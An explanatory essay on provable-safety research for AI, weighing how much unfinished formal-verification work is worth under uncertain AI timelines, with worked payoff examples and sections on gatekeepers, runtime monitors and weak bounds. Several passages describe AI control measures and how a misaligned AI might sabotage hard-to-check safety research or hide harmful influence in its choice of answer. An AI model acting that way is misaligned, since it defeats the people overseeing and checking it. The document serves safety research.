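# Does provable-safety research pay off before it is finished? Partial guarantees when the time available is uncertain

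## Provable-safety research and the time it may have

Provable-safety research is the attempt to give artificial intelligence systems, and the software and machines they act on, mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. Its main tool is formal verification, an older branch of computer science in which engineers use machine-checked proofs to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case their model of it covers. Testing, the usual alternative, checks only a sample of cases, so an attacker can look for a case the tests missed.

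Most of what advocates of provable-safety research hope for does not exist yet, and nobody knows how long they have to build it. How much that uncertainty matters depends on how useful an unfinished version would be.

### A small proof

Suppose a small program controls the beam and the door lock of a laser cutter in a workshop. The owner wants the beam never to run while the door is open. Written mathematically, this requirement becomes a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Here it forbids every state in which the beam is on and the door is open.

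Four events can change the state of the machine:

- Someone opens the door. The latch allows this only while the lock is off.
- Someone closes the door.
- Someone presses start. If the door is closed, the controller engages the lock and then turns on the beam. If the door is open, it does nothing.
- Someone presses stop. The controller turns off the beam and then releases the lock.

The engineer proves something stronger than the specification, namely that whenever the beam is on, the door is closed and the lock is engaged. The specification alone is not enough for a proof that checks the starting state and then each event, because a permitted state can lead to a forbidden one. With the beam on, the door closed and the lock off, the machine satisfies the specification, but pulling the handle would violate it. The cutter never reaches that state, but the proof has to show that it doesn't.

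The machine starts with the beam off, so the stronger statement holds initially. The door can be opened only when the lock is off, and by the same statement the beam is then already off. The door can be closed only when it is open, so the beam is off in that case too. The start event leaves the beam on with the door closed and locked, and the stop event leaves the beam off. Since no event breaks the statement, it holds after any number of events in any order, and the owner's requirement follows from it.

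The cutter has only eight possible states, so a person could have checked them all. Real programs have far too many to list, and proofs about them grow too long for anyone to read with care. Engineers therefore use a proof checker, a small program that confirms each step of a proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is routine. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for the formal language MetaMath that is 300 lines of Python and can check proofs in any area of mainstream mathematics. Much of the method's appeal for AI is that people don't have to decide whether to trust an AI that writes a proof, because the checker rejects any proof with a false step.

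The trusted base is everything that people still have to take for granted. For the cutter, it includes the proof checker, the chip, the compiler that turned the controller into machine code, and the sensor on the door. It also includes the physical assumption that a locked door stays shut. The specification is part of the trusted base too. It leaves out fire and fumes, and a controller that never switched on the beam would satisfy it.

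The same gap appears in much larger systems. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson on the Perseverance lander, whose onboard software was guaranteed to be free of certain programming faults. The guarantee did not cover the physical landing on Mars, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. Making proofs easier to produce does not close the gap either. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, the trusted base will concentrate in specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

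### Guaranteed Safe AI

The cutter's controller is a few lines long and its surroundings are simple. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what the same kind of assurance would require for an AI system acting in the world. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann, so much of the case for the approach comes from one circle of people. They use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches with three parts in common:

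- A world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, from which one can work out what would follow from a given output of the AI.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
- A verifier establishes how far the AI, or a particular output of it, satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

They define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by these three parts, subject to three conditions. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or a comparable assurance (these differ a good deal in strength). The world model must cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that bear on the specification, erring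 on the side of caution where feasible. The definition doesn't restrict how developers make the AI, which can be a neural network that nobody understands.

The demand on the world model is the hardest of these to meet, because nobody can predict exactly what people, markets or ecosystems will do. The proposed solution is to make weaker predictions that are correct. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not its exact value. The cutter's proof already worked this way, since it assumed nothing about which button people would press or when. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general like that, with a model that allows a whole set of possible behaviours and a verifier that approves an action only if it is safe under all of them. A verifier using such a cautious model will also reject many harmless actions. *In response to critiques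 of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a test that would pass a virus as safe only if none of its proteins could help it into a human cell, and concedes that the test would also block some useful gene therapies.

Even a correct safety proof gives a weaker guarantee for longer plans, because even a cautious model can be wrong at any step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over a thousand steps and 37% over ten thousand.

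### What a finished program would look like

The full program here means provable-safety research continued until guarantees cover the dangerous actions of highly capable AI. Its advocates have described two different end points.

A gatekeeper is a checking system that lets an AI's output reach the world only if the output passes verification against the specification. For example, an AI that balances an electricity grid would propose a schedule. The gatekeeper would work out the schedule's consequences in a model of the grid, and would send the schedule to the control room only with a proof or a bound attached. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began with the aim of building such a gatekeeper, and ARIA (2024) named grid balancing and clinical trial design as applications.

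A clever AI might still hide something harmful in its choice among several acceptable answers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a second proof, that no other answer meets the requirements. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit of information. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, limiting how much choice the AI has would still give some of the protection.

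According to the same reply to critics, gatekeepers are meant to contain AI strong enough to greatly increase the harm a rogue actor could do, but not strong enough to discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. They suit domains with solid science behind them, such as supply chains and power grids, but not chatbots. A finished gatekeeper program would therefore consist of many gatekeepers and a fast way of making more. People would also have to use them, since a gatekeeper has no effect on an AI that is run without one. Ammann records that the original British plan included building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such a check.

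Tegmark and Omohundro would instead put the guarantees into everything a dangerous AI might use. Programs would be distributed as proof-carrying code, which is software with a proof of its own compliance attached, and provably compliant hardware would run nothing else. Devices such as drones and laboratory machines would operate under what they call provable contracts. These are rules, and secure hardware would check that they are met before any physical action. AI could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

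Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. Under their scheme, the design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, the data centre would not run uncertified AI, the DNA synthesiser would not operate without its own safety proof, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off. Each barrier would hold even if the model were stolen or free for anyone to download, whereas a user could remove a gatekeeper from such a model. The scheme requires a global standard for powerful hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move to AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They also hold that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI, which is a much stronger claim than that it is useful.

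### Timelines, takeoff and the window

Either version would take years, and nobody knows when the development window will close. This window is the time left before AI becomes too capable or too widespread for new safety work to change the outcome.

The time available for provable-safety research may be short for two independent reasons. Powerful AI may arrive soon (short timelines), or AI may go quickly from roughly human-level to far beyond it (fast takeoff). This takeoff period may last months or decades. Suppose AI reaches human level in 2028, then improves gradually and becomes far superhuman only in 2043. Timelines are short in this case, but researchers have fifteen more years to work with very capable assistants and to learn from systems that are dangerous but not overwhelming. Now suppose AI doesn't reach human level until 2050 and is far past it by the following spring. Researchers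 have more than two decades, but they spend nearly all of them without such assistants, and they have almost no time to correct a mistake once human-level systems exist.

Forecasters model timelines and takeoff separately. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The median date was mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland, two of the project's forecasters. In a comment on the update, Lifland attributed most of that gap to different estimates of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing, and of how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete. They disagreed about takeoff mainly because they had different estimates of how fast AI improves at judging which research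 to pursue. Using Lifland's estimate in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthened the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. A single update later in 2026 shortened the project's timelines slightly, while a correction for the time needed to train new models made takeoff in its model somewhat slower.

Other forecasters put the deadline much further off. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May. It asked when most of the panel would agree that a commercially available AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050, with a quarter of the probability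 before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median date of 2047. These dates leave out the chance that it does not happen this century. Including the median expert's 20% chance of that gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the even-odds date is after 2050.

The 2028 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones, since automating software engineering is narrower than outdoing professionals in every office job. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. The forecasting team Sentinel set a harder target than the institute's, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, yet its median of 2039 is eleven years earlier, with a range from 2028 to 2050. Sentinel assumed no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, which makes its date earlier. The AI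 Futures Project's later forecasts likewise assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Even on that assumption, the third forecaster in the project's later update put 60% on an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, leaving a 20% chance that it would not arrive by then.

None of these people forecast how long the window will last. It could close before any of the milestones if weaker systems spread widely enough, or stay open well past them in a slow takeoff. A researcher choosing a project in December 2026 has to take seriously both a window of two or three years and one of twenty-five. A worldwide standard for provably compliant hardware is hard to imagine within the shorter window.

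### The claim under test

Such a researcher needs to know the payoff curve, which is the value of the work as a function of how much of it is finished. An unfinished program can still produce partial guarantees, which are proved statements that are weaker, shorter-lived or narrower than the program aims for. It can also produce verified components, such as an operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness inside a larger system that has none. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such results to be valuable, and say that remote kill switches and verified sensors would help even if the most ambitious proposals failed. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect early gains, for instance from a proof that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. But they expect a sufficiently powerful and malicious AI to find and exploit any flaw the proofs leave open, so it is unclear how much protection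 an incomplete set of guarantees would give.

If provable-safety research starts to pay off well before it is finished, it is still useful when time is short, because whatever is in use when time runs out keeps its value. If it yields almost nothing until the full program is complete, it needs a long time, and every forecast near 2028 counts heavily against it.

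## How the value of unfinished work depends on the time available

Let x be the share of the full program that researchers have completed, from 0 to 1. The payoff curve V(x) is the value of what they would leave behind if they stopped at x. Value means harm prevented, including harm prevented along the way, on a scale where the complete program scores 100.

The length of the development window, T, is uncertain, and so is x(T), the share of the work that will be complete when the window closes. The expected payoff, E[V(x(T))], is the average value of what would exist at the end of each possible window, weighted by the probability of that window.

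Research can progress steadily without paying off steadily. After checking three of the laser cutter's four events, the engineer has done most of the work, but the owner still has no guarantee, because the fourth event might turn on the beam with the door open. Any bug she found along the way has some value. Still, a funder who sees a team prove more each year learns about x but may learn nothing about V.

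### A worked example

Suppose the full program takes ten years. The time available is 2 years with probability 0.3, 5 years with probability 0.4 and 12 years with probability 0.3, so 20%, 50% or 100% of the program gets done. If value is proportional to the work done, the expected payoff is 0.3 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 100%, or 56% of the finished program's value.

Now suppose new forecasts make short windows more likely, changing the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares four payoff curves before and after this change.

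| Payoff curve | Value after 2, 5 and 12 years | Expected payoff, first odds | Expected payoff, shorter odds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0, 0, 100 | 30 | 10 | 67% |
| Rises with the square of x | 4, 25, 100 | 41 | 20 | 52% |
| Proportional to x | 20, 50, 100 | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Rises with the square root of x | 45, 71, 100 | 72 | 58 | 19% |

An all-or-nothing program has value only in the twelve-year window, so it loses two thirds of its expected value when that window becomes a third as likely. The square-root program is already worth 45 after two years and loses a much smaller share. The four programs' losses are closer in points (20, 21, 19 and 14) than in percentages, because the programs that produce value early had higher expected values to begin with.

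In the example, people work at a constant pace, an assumption that would be wrong if AI came to do much of the work. Every curve also ends at the same value.

### Working to an unknown deadline

Computer scientists have a theory of how to work when an answer may be needed at any moment. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) traces it to research from the late 1980s on anytime algorithms, whose answers improve gradually with computing time. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any point and return its best answer so far. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance, and may return nothing useful if stopped early. The two types correspond closely to incremental and all-or-nothing payoffs, respectively.

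A programmer can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer time limits. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes. Someone who interrupts just before the 15-minute mark gets the result of the four-minute run, but a programmer who knew the deadline could have spent nearly all 15 minutes on one run. As the runs get longer, the worst-case ratio of the time available to the longest completed run approaches four. For one problem on one processor, no schedule can guarantee a better ratio.

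A research team could do the same thing by completing a one-year version of its program, then a two-year version, then a four-year version. Suppose each version starts from scratch and a version that takes n years is worth 10n. In windows of 2, 5 and 12 years, the team would end up with the one-year, two-year and four-year versions. On the first odds, the expected payoff is 23, which is worse than the 30 from going straight for the full program. On the shorter odds it is 16, which is better than the full program's 10. Real teams would keep what they learnt from each version, which would raise the payoff. But some goals, such as a worldwide hardware standard, may have no useful one-year version, which might lower it.

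Google DeepMind has adopted the word "anytime" for its safety research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want safety measures that a developer could put in place quickly whenever needed. Such measures fit the way companies already train and run models, and include monitoring, AI-assisted oversight during training, and limits on what a model can access.

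They acknowledge that other approaches could offer more robust and general theoretical guarantees, but consider it unclear whether those would be ready in time. They leave foundational work that might take many years outside the paper's scope. They also set aside precautions against accidental harm, and mention software that verifies the safety of an AI's actions only in a short list of those precautions.

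The plan is quick to apply partly because its scope is limited. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will not jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research that go into them. If so, developers can prepare for the next few steps in capability and leave stronger systems for later, even if those steps come in quick succession. The plan also depends on AI continuing to develop in roughly its current form, and they say many of its parts would no longer be appropriate after a change of paradigm.

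*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of that approach, argues that the field as a whole should have an "anytime" portfolio, a mix of projects that gives people the most effective protection feasible at each stage. Such a portfolio can include a project that gives no protection for ten years, as long as others provide it in the meantime. Provable-safety research could therefore belong in the portfolio even if it gave no protection until it was finished, although that would limit how much of the field's effort it should get.

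### Why early value may not make the case robust

Even if unfinished work has value, the case for doing it can still depend on the length of the window. A project may lose nothing under shorter forecasts simply because it has little to lose. Suppose a team could prove one login system correct in a month and would then stop, for a value of 2. That project is worth 2 in every window, while the all-or-nothing program is still worth 10 after losing two thirds of its expected value.

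Early results may also stop working during takeoff. Suppose the complete program would hold against far-superhuman AI, but an unfinished version would keep only a quarter of its value. With a proportional curve, the expected payoff then falls from 56 to 36.5 on the first odds and from 37 to 16.75 on the shorter odds. Moving from the first odds to the shorter ones now reduces the expected payoff by 54% instead of 34%, which is about the same reduction as with the curve that rises with the square of x.

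How much value unfinished work keeps as AI advances depends on what has been proved and on the speed of takeoff. A proof about a power station's control software remains valid however capable AI becomes, but a more capable AI may find an attack that the proof's assumptions don't account for. In a slow takeoff, people might have time to extend the proof. The work will also have provided some of its value by then. If verified software prevents a disaster in 2028, that benefit remains even if a new kind of attack appears in 2035.

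The main alternatives have a similar weakness. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* recommends building many largely independent ways to detect misalignment, which is when an AI works against its developers' intentions. Developers would examine a model's internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour, and keep monitoring after release. If they found a warning sign, they would restart from an earlier stage of training. *Putting up Bumpers* predicts that half a dozen good methods will be enough for AI at about the level of human experts, but that the strategy will start to fail for substantially superhuman systems. The plan is for earlier AI systems to be doing a significant part of the safety research by then.

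Shah and colleagues also rely on such a handover, which they call bootstrapping. They point out that only an aligned model can help much with it. Monitoring and access controls can stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm, but they can't make it do research as well as it can, and it may sabotage work that people find hard to check. Mathematical proofs are a partial exception, since a proof checker can catch sabotage there, though not in the specification.

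So even if early results last, people have to compare them with what the same effort could achieve elsewhere. The Anthropic essay considers aiming for the kind of understanding aerospace engineers have, but rejects this as a project with "little hope of paying out if things move quickly". The remark is about the science of alignment, not formal verification, but it applies to any research that takes many years to become useful.

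Suppose the people in the example could instead build safeguards worth 40 in every window. The proportional program is worth more than this under the first odds, at 56, but less under the odds that favor shorter windows, at 37. The change in forecast therefore reverses the decision, even though the program's payoff is incremental. The square-root program would be worth more than the safeguards under both sets of odds.

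*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* disputes the claim that other approaches are a better use of time. It argues that current safety methods will probably be inadequate for the level of AI that gatekeepers would contain, and that the leading companies had no concrete plan for that level. As its author understood them, the companies hoped to have a better idea by the time such systems arrived, and some had promised to pause if they did not. If this argument is right, the figure of 40 for the alternative is too high in the longer windows. It may still be right for the two-year window, where the systems in question are closer to today's.

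### Protection, inputs and evidence

The claim that provable-safety research is useful before it is finished can mean at least three things. Unfinished work may protect something now, provide inputs to later work, or produce evidence that changes what other people attempt. A single project can do all three, but the value of each depends differently on the time available.

Protection is the easiest benefit of unfinished work to count. A verified login system keeps out intruders from the day someone installs it, even if the rest of the research program is never finished. How relevant this is to the worst risks from AI is uncertain. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader thought most of the agenda would be of little use on short timelines, except for software security. A critic agreed that better security would be great but said it was not really an AI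 safety agenda. Another commenter replied that an AI company might have a well-aligned system powerful enough to help slow a dangerous race, and lose that advantage when a hostile state stole a copy. On that view, ordinary computer security is part of AI safety, and a partial guarantee could be valuable well before anyone can guarantee anything about the AI itself.

Libraries of proofs, languages for describing the world mathematically, and people who know how to use them are inputs to later work. Their value depends on having time to use them, though they may look like early results. Suppose a team spends two years building a tool that then doubles its pace, so it finishes the ten-year program in seven years. With a proportional curve, the work is worth nothing after two years, 60 after five and 100 after twelve. Building the tool lowers the expected payoff from 56 to 54 on the first odds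 and from 37 to 28 on the shorter odds. A tool that makes the program much faster can therefore be a bad choice when the time available is probably short.

The calculation would come out better if the tool had other users, if it were useful before it was complete, or if AI systems could use the same libraries after human researchers had run out of time. That last benefit might be hard to separate from what the AI systems could have built for themselves.

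A project that protects nothing itself can still produce evidence that changes what others attempt. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) lists, among the agency's aims for any of its programmes, a capability that "changes the perception of what's possible or valuable". A successful demonstration might persuade a company to use verification or a regulator to ask for it. The critic who doubted that security belonged to AI safety also called the larger agenda vaporware, but said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if he might lose a bet over it. A serious but failed attempt to build a gatekeeper could also be useful if it showed that nobody can write an adequate specification, because other researchers could then stop trying earlier than they would have.

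This kind of value also takes time, because other people have to see the evidence and act on it. This could take a few months for a company that is already interested, or many years for an international standard. A demonstration in a well-understood domain such as grid balancing may also be weak evidence about domains where the science is poor.

### When to do which work

A small literature covers when to do different kinds of safety work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people see threats that could destroy humanity or its future less clearly when those threats are distant. Someone who works on a particular solution decades in advance may choose the wrong problem or approach, or do work that would have happened anyway. All else being equal, specific research is worth more when the threat is close.

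Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Ord's examples included correcting the direction of a field, improving the skills of people and organisations, and attracting more people or money. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or better direction might produce ten times as much value. He wrote that early technical research could still be worthwhile, but mainly for its effects on these other things, for example by making a subject respectable enough to attract academics.

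Ord also discussed serial depth, which matters when one stage of a project must be complete before the next can begin, so extra workers can't fully make up for a late start. He was less certain of this factor than of the others. It seems important for provable safety, since secure devices need verified chips, and a legal requirement to use such devices has to wait until someone can make them.

When Ord was writing, surveyed AI researchers gave median dates of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI, 25 to 35 years away. Those dates are now 14 and 24 years away, and some forecasters expect powerful AI much sooner, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait than it was. Nearsightedness also affects some parts of provable-safety research more than others. A gatekeeper checks outputs, so it would not necessarily become obsolete if companies changed how they build AI, but a detailed model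 of today's software or electricity grid could go out of date quickly.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more technical work immediately. Many people will be able to prepare for AI that arrives late, but only those already working can prepare for AI that arrives early. He compared the value v of a little extra work on two problems, S for AI arriving within twenty years and L for AI arriving in the fifty years after that:

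v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

In this model, p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant present work will be, and r is the total effort people will eventually put into it. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these medians makes extra work on early AI about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely.

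In a second model, extra work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase at the deadline. The result then depends only on the probabilities and the amount of past work on each problem. This model favoured work on later AI by about 1.5 to 1. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and individual estimates varied enough to change the answer.

In these models, "soon" meant by about 2035. If AI were as likely to arrive by then as later, and the other estimates stayed the same, the models would favour early work by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. The other estimates have surely changed too, because far more people now work on AI safety, which reduces the value of each additional person's work.

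Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem grows with the logarithm of the effort, and warned that his conclusions depended heavily on this assumption. It makes sense when nobody has even a rough idea of how hard a problem is, since each doubling of effort then adds about the same chance of success. Suppose an all-or-nothing program will take between 1 and 100 years, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance of finishing is then 15% within two years, 35% within five, 50% within ten and 54% within twelve. The expected payoff is 35 on the first odds of the worked example and 25 on the shorter odds, a loss of 28% instead of 67%.

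Partial results contribute nothing to these figures. The program loses less of its expected payoff only because it might turn out to be easy. If it needs between 5 and 20 years, a range whose midpoint on the logarithmic scale is also ten, the expected payoffs are 19 and 6, and the loss is again two thirds. So advocates can defend an all-or-nothing program on short timelines if they think it has a real chance of being easy. Anyone who is sure that it needs at least five years has to defend it by pointing to partial results or a long window.

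The worked example also assumes that the complete program is worth 100 whenever it arrives. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to doubt this. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the later worlds, governments and others will probably have done more to prevent an AI takeover, and the risk will probably be lower, so a finished program would have less left to prevent. This lowers the value of an all-or-nothing payoff most, because that payoff comes only in long windows. But the note also estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30 to 50% more if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, partly because extreme concentration of power is less likely.

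Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover probably do the most good if this automation is two to ten years away. Direct work has the most effect towards the shorter end of that range, and money towards the longer end, when there is time to found organisations and train researchers. A funder may therefore have good reason to support a slow program even if an experienced safety researcher who could start other work immediately should not join it.

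Ord returned to the subject in 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from then. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect, for example, keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He thinks people working on AI risk are probably underrating projects that take five years or more. He also notes that safety research is more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of doing direct work immediately and can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

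The same method gives a rough value for a ten-year, all-or-nothing program that starts at the end of 2026. If the window closes when transformative AI arrives, Ord's median implies that the program keeps a little more than half its value. On Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord presents it, about 24% of the probability lies beyond January 2037, so the program keeps about a quarter. To match an equally costly project that delivers its benefits immediately, the program would need to be two to four times as valuable when complete.

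A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Broad Timelines* expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if timelines turn out to be long, and thought that work aimed at long timelines usually transfers less well to short ones. For provable safety, this would favour starting with guarantees that people can use within a few years and can later strengthen or combine.

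## Weaker and local guarantees, and how they combine

A guarantee can fall short of the full program's aims because it is less certain, expires, or covers less. Suppose engineers prove that an AI-run pump has at most a 1% chance of overfilling its tank in the next hour. This guarantee is partial in all three ways. Its value depends on whether they can renew it every hour and whether they can combine it with proofs about the rest of the plant.

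### Degrees of strength

The laser cutter had the strongest kind of guarantee, a yes-or-no proof that something never happens. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes two weaker kinds. A sound bound is a proven upper limit on a probability, such as a 1% limit on the chance that a subsystem exceeds 15°C while it operates. A convergent estimate is proven only to approach a correct value if the computation runs long enough.

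A guarantee that holds after a finite number of samples is more useful to someone who has to decide today than one that holds only in the limit. Suppose an engineer simulates 10,000 days on a power grid and sees no blackout. If the days are independent random draws from her world model, she can say with 95% confidence that the blackout rate in that model is below about 3 in 10,000. But if her method is only certain to explore all the possibilities eventually, it may not yet have reached the rare combination of faults that causes a blackout. Her estimate will get closer to the truth with more computation, but she can't tell how close it is now, so the 10,000 days without a blackout don't give her a bound on the rate.

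Dalrymple and colleagues grade the three parts of a Guaranteed Safe AI system by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lower levels | Middle levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: learned causal models, tested against models made by people; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
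| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic that relies on learned concepts; 5: parts written by AI and audited by people | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none; 1–3: tests; 4–5: automated searches for failures | 6–7: estimates that converge eventually | 8: estimates with a known error after a finite time; 9: a sound bound or proof; 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

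A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Engineers can already reach level 9 for some software and for controllers of well-understood machines. The specifications in these cases are usually at level 3, which Dalrymple and colleagues call routine in controller design. They rate the best hand-built world models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5.

An AI that deals with people, markets or ecosystems is much harder to cover with a guarantee. Its world model would probably have to be learned, which in practice means levels 1 to 3, and nobody has a level 7 specification. Large neural networks are mostly checked with tests and automated searches for failures. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that even simple proofs about software took a lot of specialist labour. AI has since made proofs much easier to find, but this helps most with the verifier. Even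 a level 9 proof guarantees only what will happen in the world model, which at level 1 is a simulator that nobody understands.

### Guarantees that expire

The critic Andrew Dickson expects formal methods to provide, at best, guarantees about approximations of the world "over short periods of time". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could use such guarantees to run an AI for a fixed period, then shut it down or put it in a safe mode unless they had a new proof. A shorter period leaves less to verify but requires the next proof sooner.

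Renewing a guarantee does not remove the risk that the world model is wrong. If that risk is the same at every step, ten consecutive thousand-step guarantees are no more likely to all hold than one ten-thousand-step guarantee. Renewal helps only if operators use the pauses between guarantees to check the real state of the system and correct the model.

Shutting down can also be dangerous, for example in a car on a motorway. Engineers have long dealt with this through the simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes. An advanced controller that nobody has fully verified does the normal work. A monitor watches for trouble and, when necessary, hands control to a simpler backup that engineers have proved safe. On some aircraft, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the plane and pulls it up.

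The monitor has to check both that the next state is safe and that the backup can keep the system safe from there. For example, a car heading for a wall at full speed is still undamaged when it gets too close to brake in time.

Proving a backup controller safe in advance can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to do so. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control.) In a self-driving car, their design would work like this:

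1. The advanced controller proposes a command, such as starting to change lane.
2. The backup controller extends the command into a complete plan, such as changing lane, pulling over and stopping.
3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the car would stay safe forever, the module stores this plan in place of the previous one. If not, or if the simulation takes too long, it keeps the previous plan.
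4. The car carries out the first command in the stored plan, and the cycle starts again.

As long as new plans keep passing, each one replaces the previous one before the car pulls over.

The safety proof has the same form as the laser cutter's. It shows that, at every step, the stored plan will keep the car safe forever from wherever the car is. The engineers supply a first plan that does this. Carrying out one command of a safe plan leaves the rest of the plan safe, and the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. The proof makes no assumptions about either controller, so both can be neural networks that make mistakes. The trusted base still includes the decision module and its model of the car.

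Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards one another. With three aircraft, a system based on neural networks let two of them pass within 175 feet. With a decision module set to keep them at least 1,500 feet apart, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In a test with fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. The module checked plans by simulating the aircraft without random disturbances. With disturbances, it would have to calculate every state the aircraft might reach, which the paper called intractable at the time for large nonlinear systems.

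*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this design to answer the complaint about short guarantees, arguing that the advanced controller needs checking only a couple of steps ahead because the backup can take over. That is true, but each check still relies on the claim that the backup will stay safe indefinitely. The design therefore suits machines that can reach a safe state, such as a car that can stop or a drone that can land. If an AI has emailed someone the design of a virus, no later command can make the situation safe, so the check has to catch the email before the AI sends it.

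### True but useless

A decision module that rejected every new plan would satisfy the safety theorem. The car would follow its first plan, pull over and stay there. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the advanced controller always keeps control if three conditions hold. The advanced controller's commands must always leave the car a safe way out, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. Real components may not meet any of these conditions.

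A bound can also be too loose to help. Interval arithmetic is a way to bound the result of a calculation that takes little computation. It replaces each number with a range, then works out the lowest and highest possible result of each operation. If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but the simplest version of the method treats the two x's as if they could have different values. The lowest result is then 0 − 1 and the highest is 1 − 0, so the bound is [−1, 1]. This bound is correct, but it can't be used to prove that the result stays below 0.5.

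Splitting the range of x into ten equal parts and bounding each one separately narrows the result to [−0.1, 0.1]. But a calculation with a hundred inputs, each split into ten parts, has 10^100 combinations to check.

Large neural networks chain many such calculations together. If every layer doubled the width of the range, an uncertainty of one part in a billion would grow to more than 1 after thirty layers. Critics expect interval bounds on large language models to widen in this way until they are useless. Even rounding errors would be a problem, because they can vary from run to run when chips add numbers in a different order, and a worst-case bound has to allow for the most harmful combination of errors.

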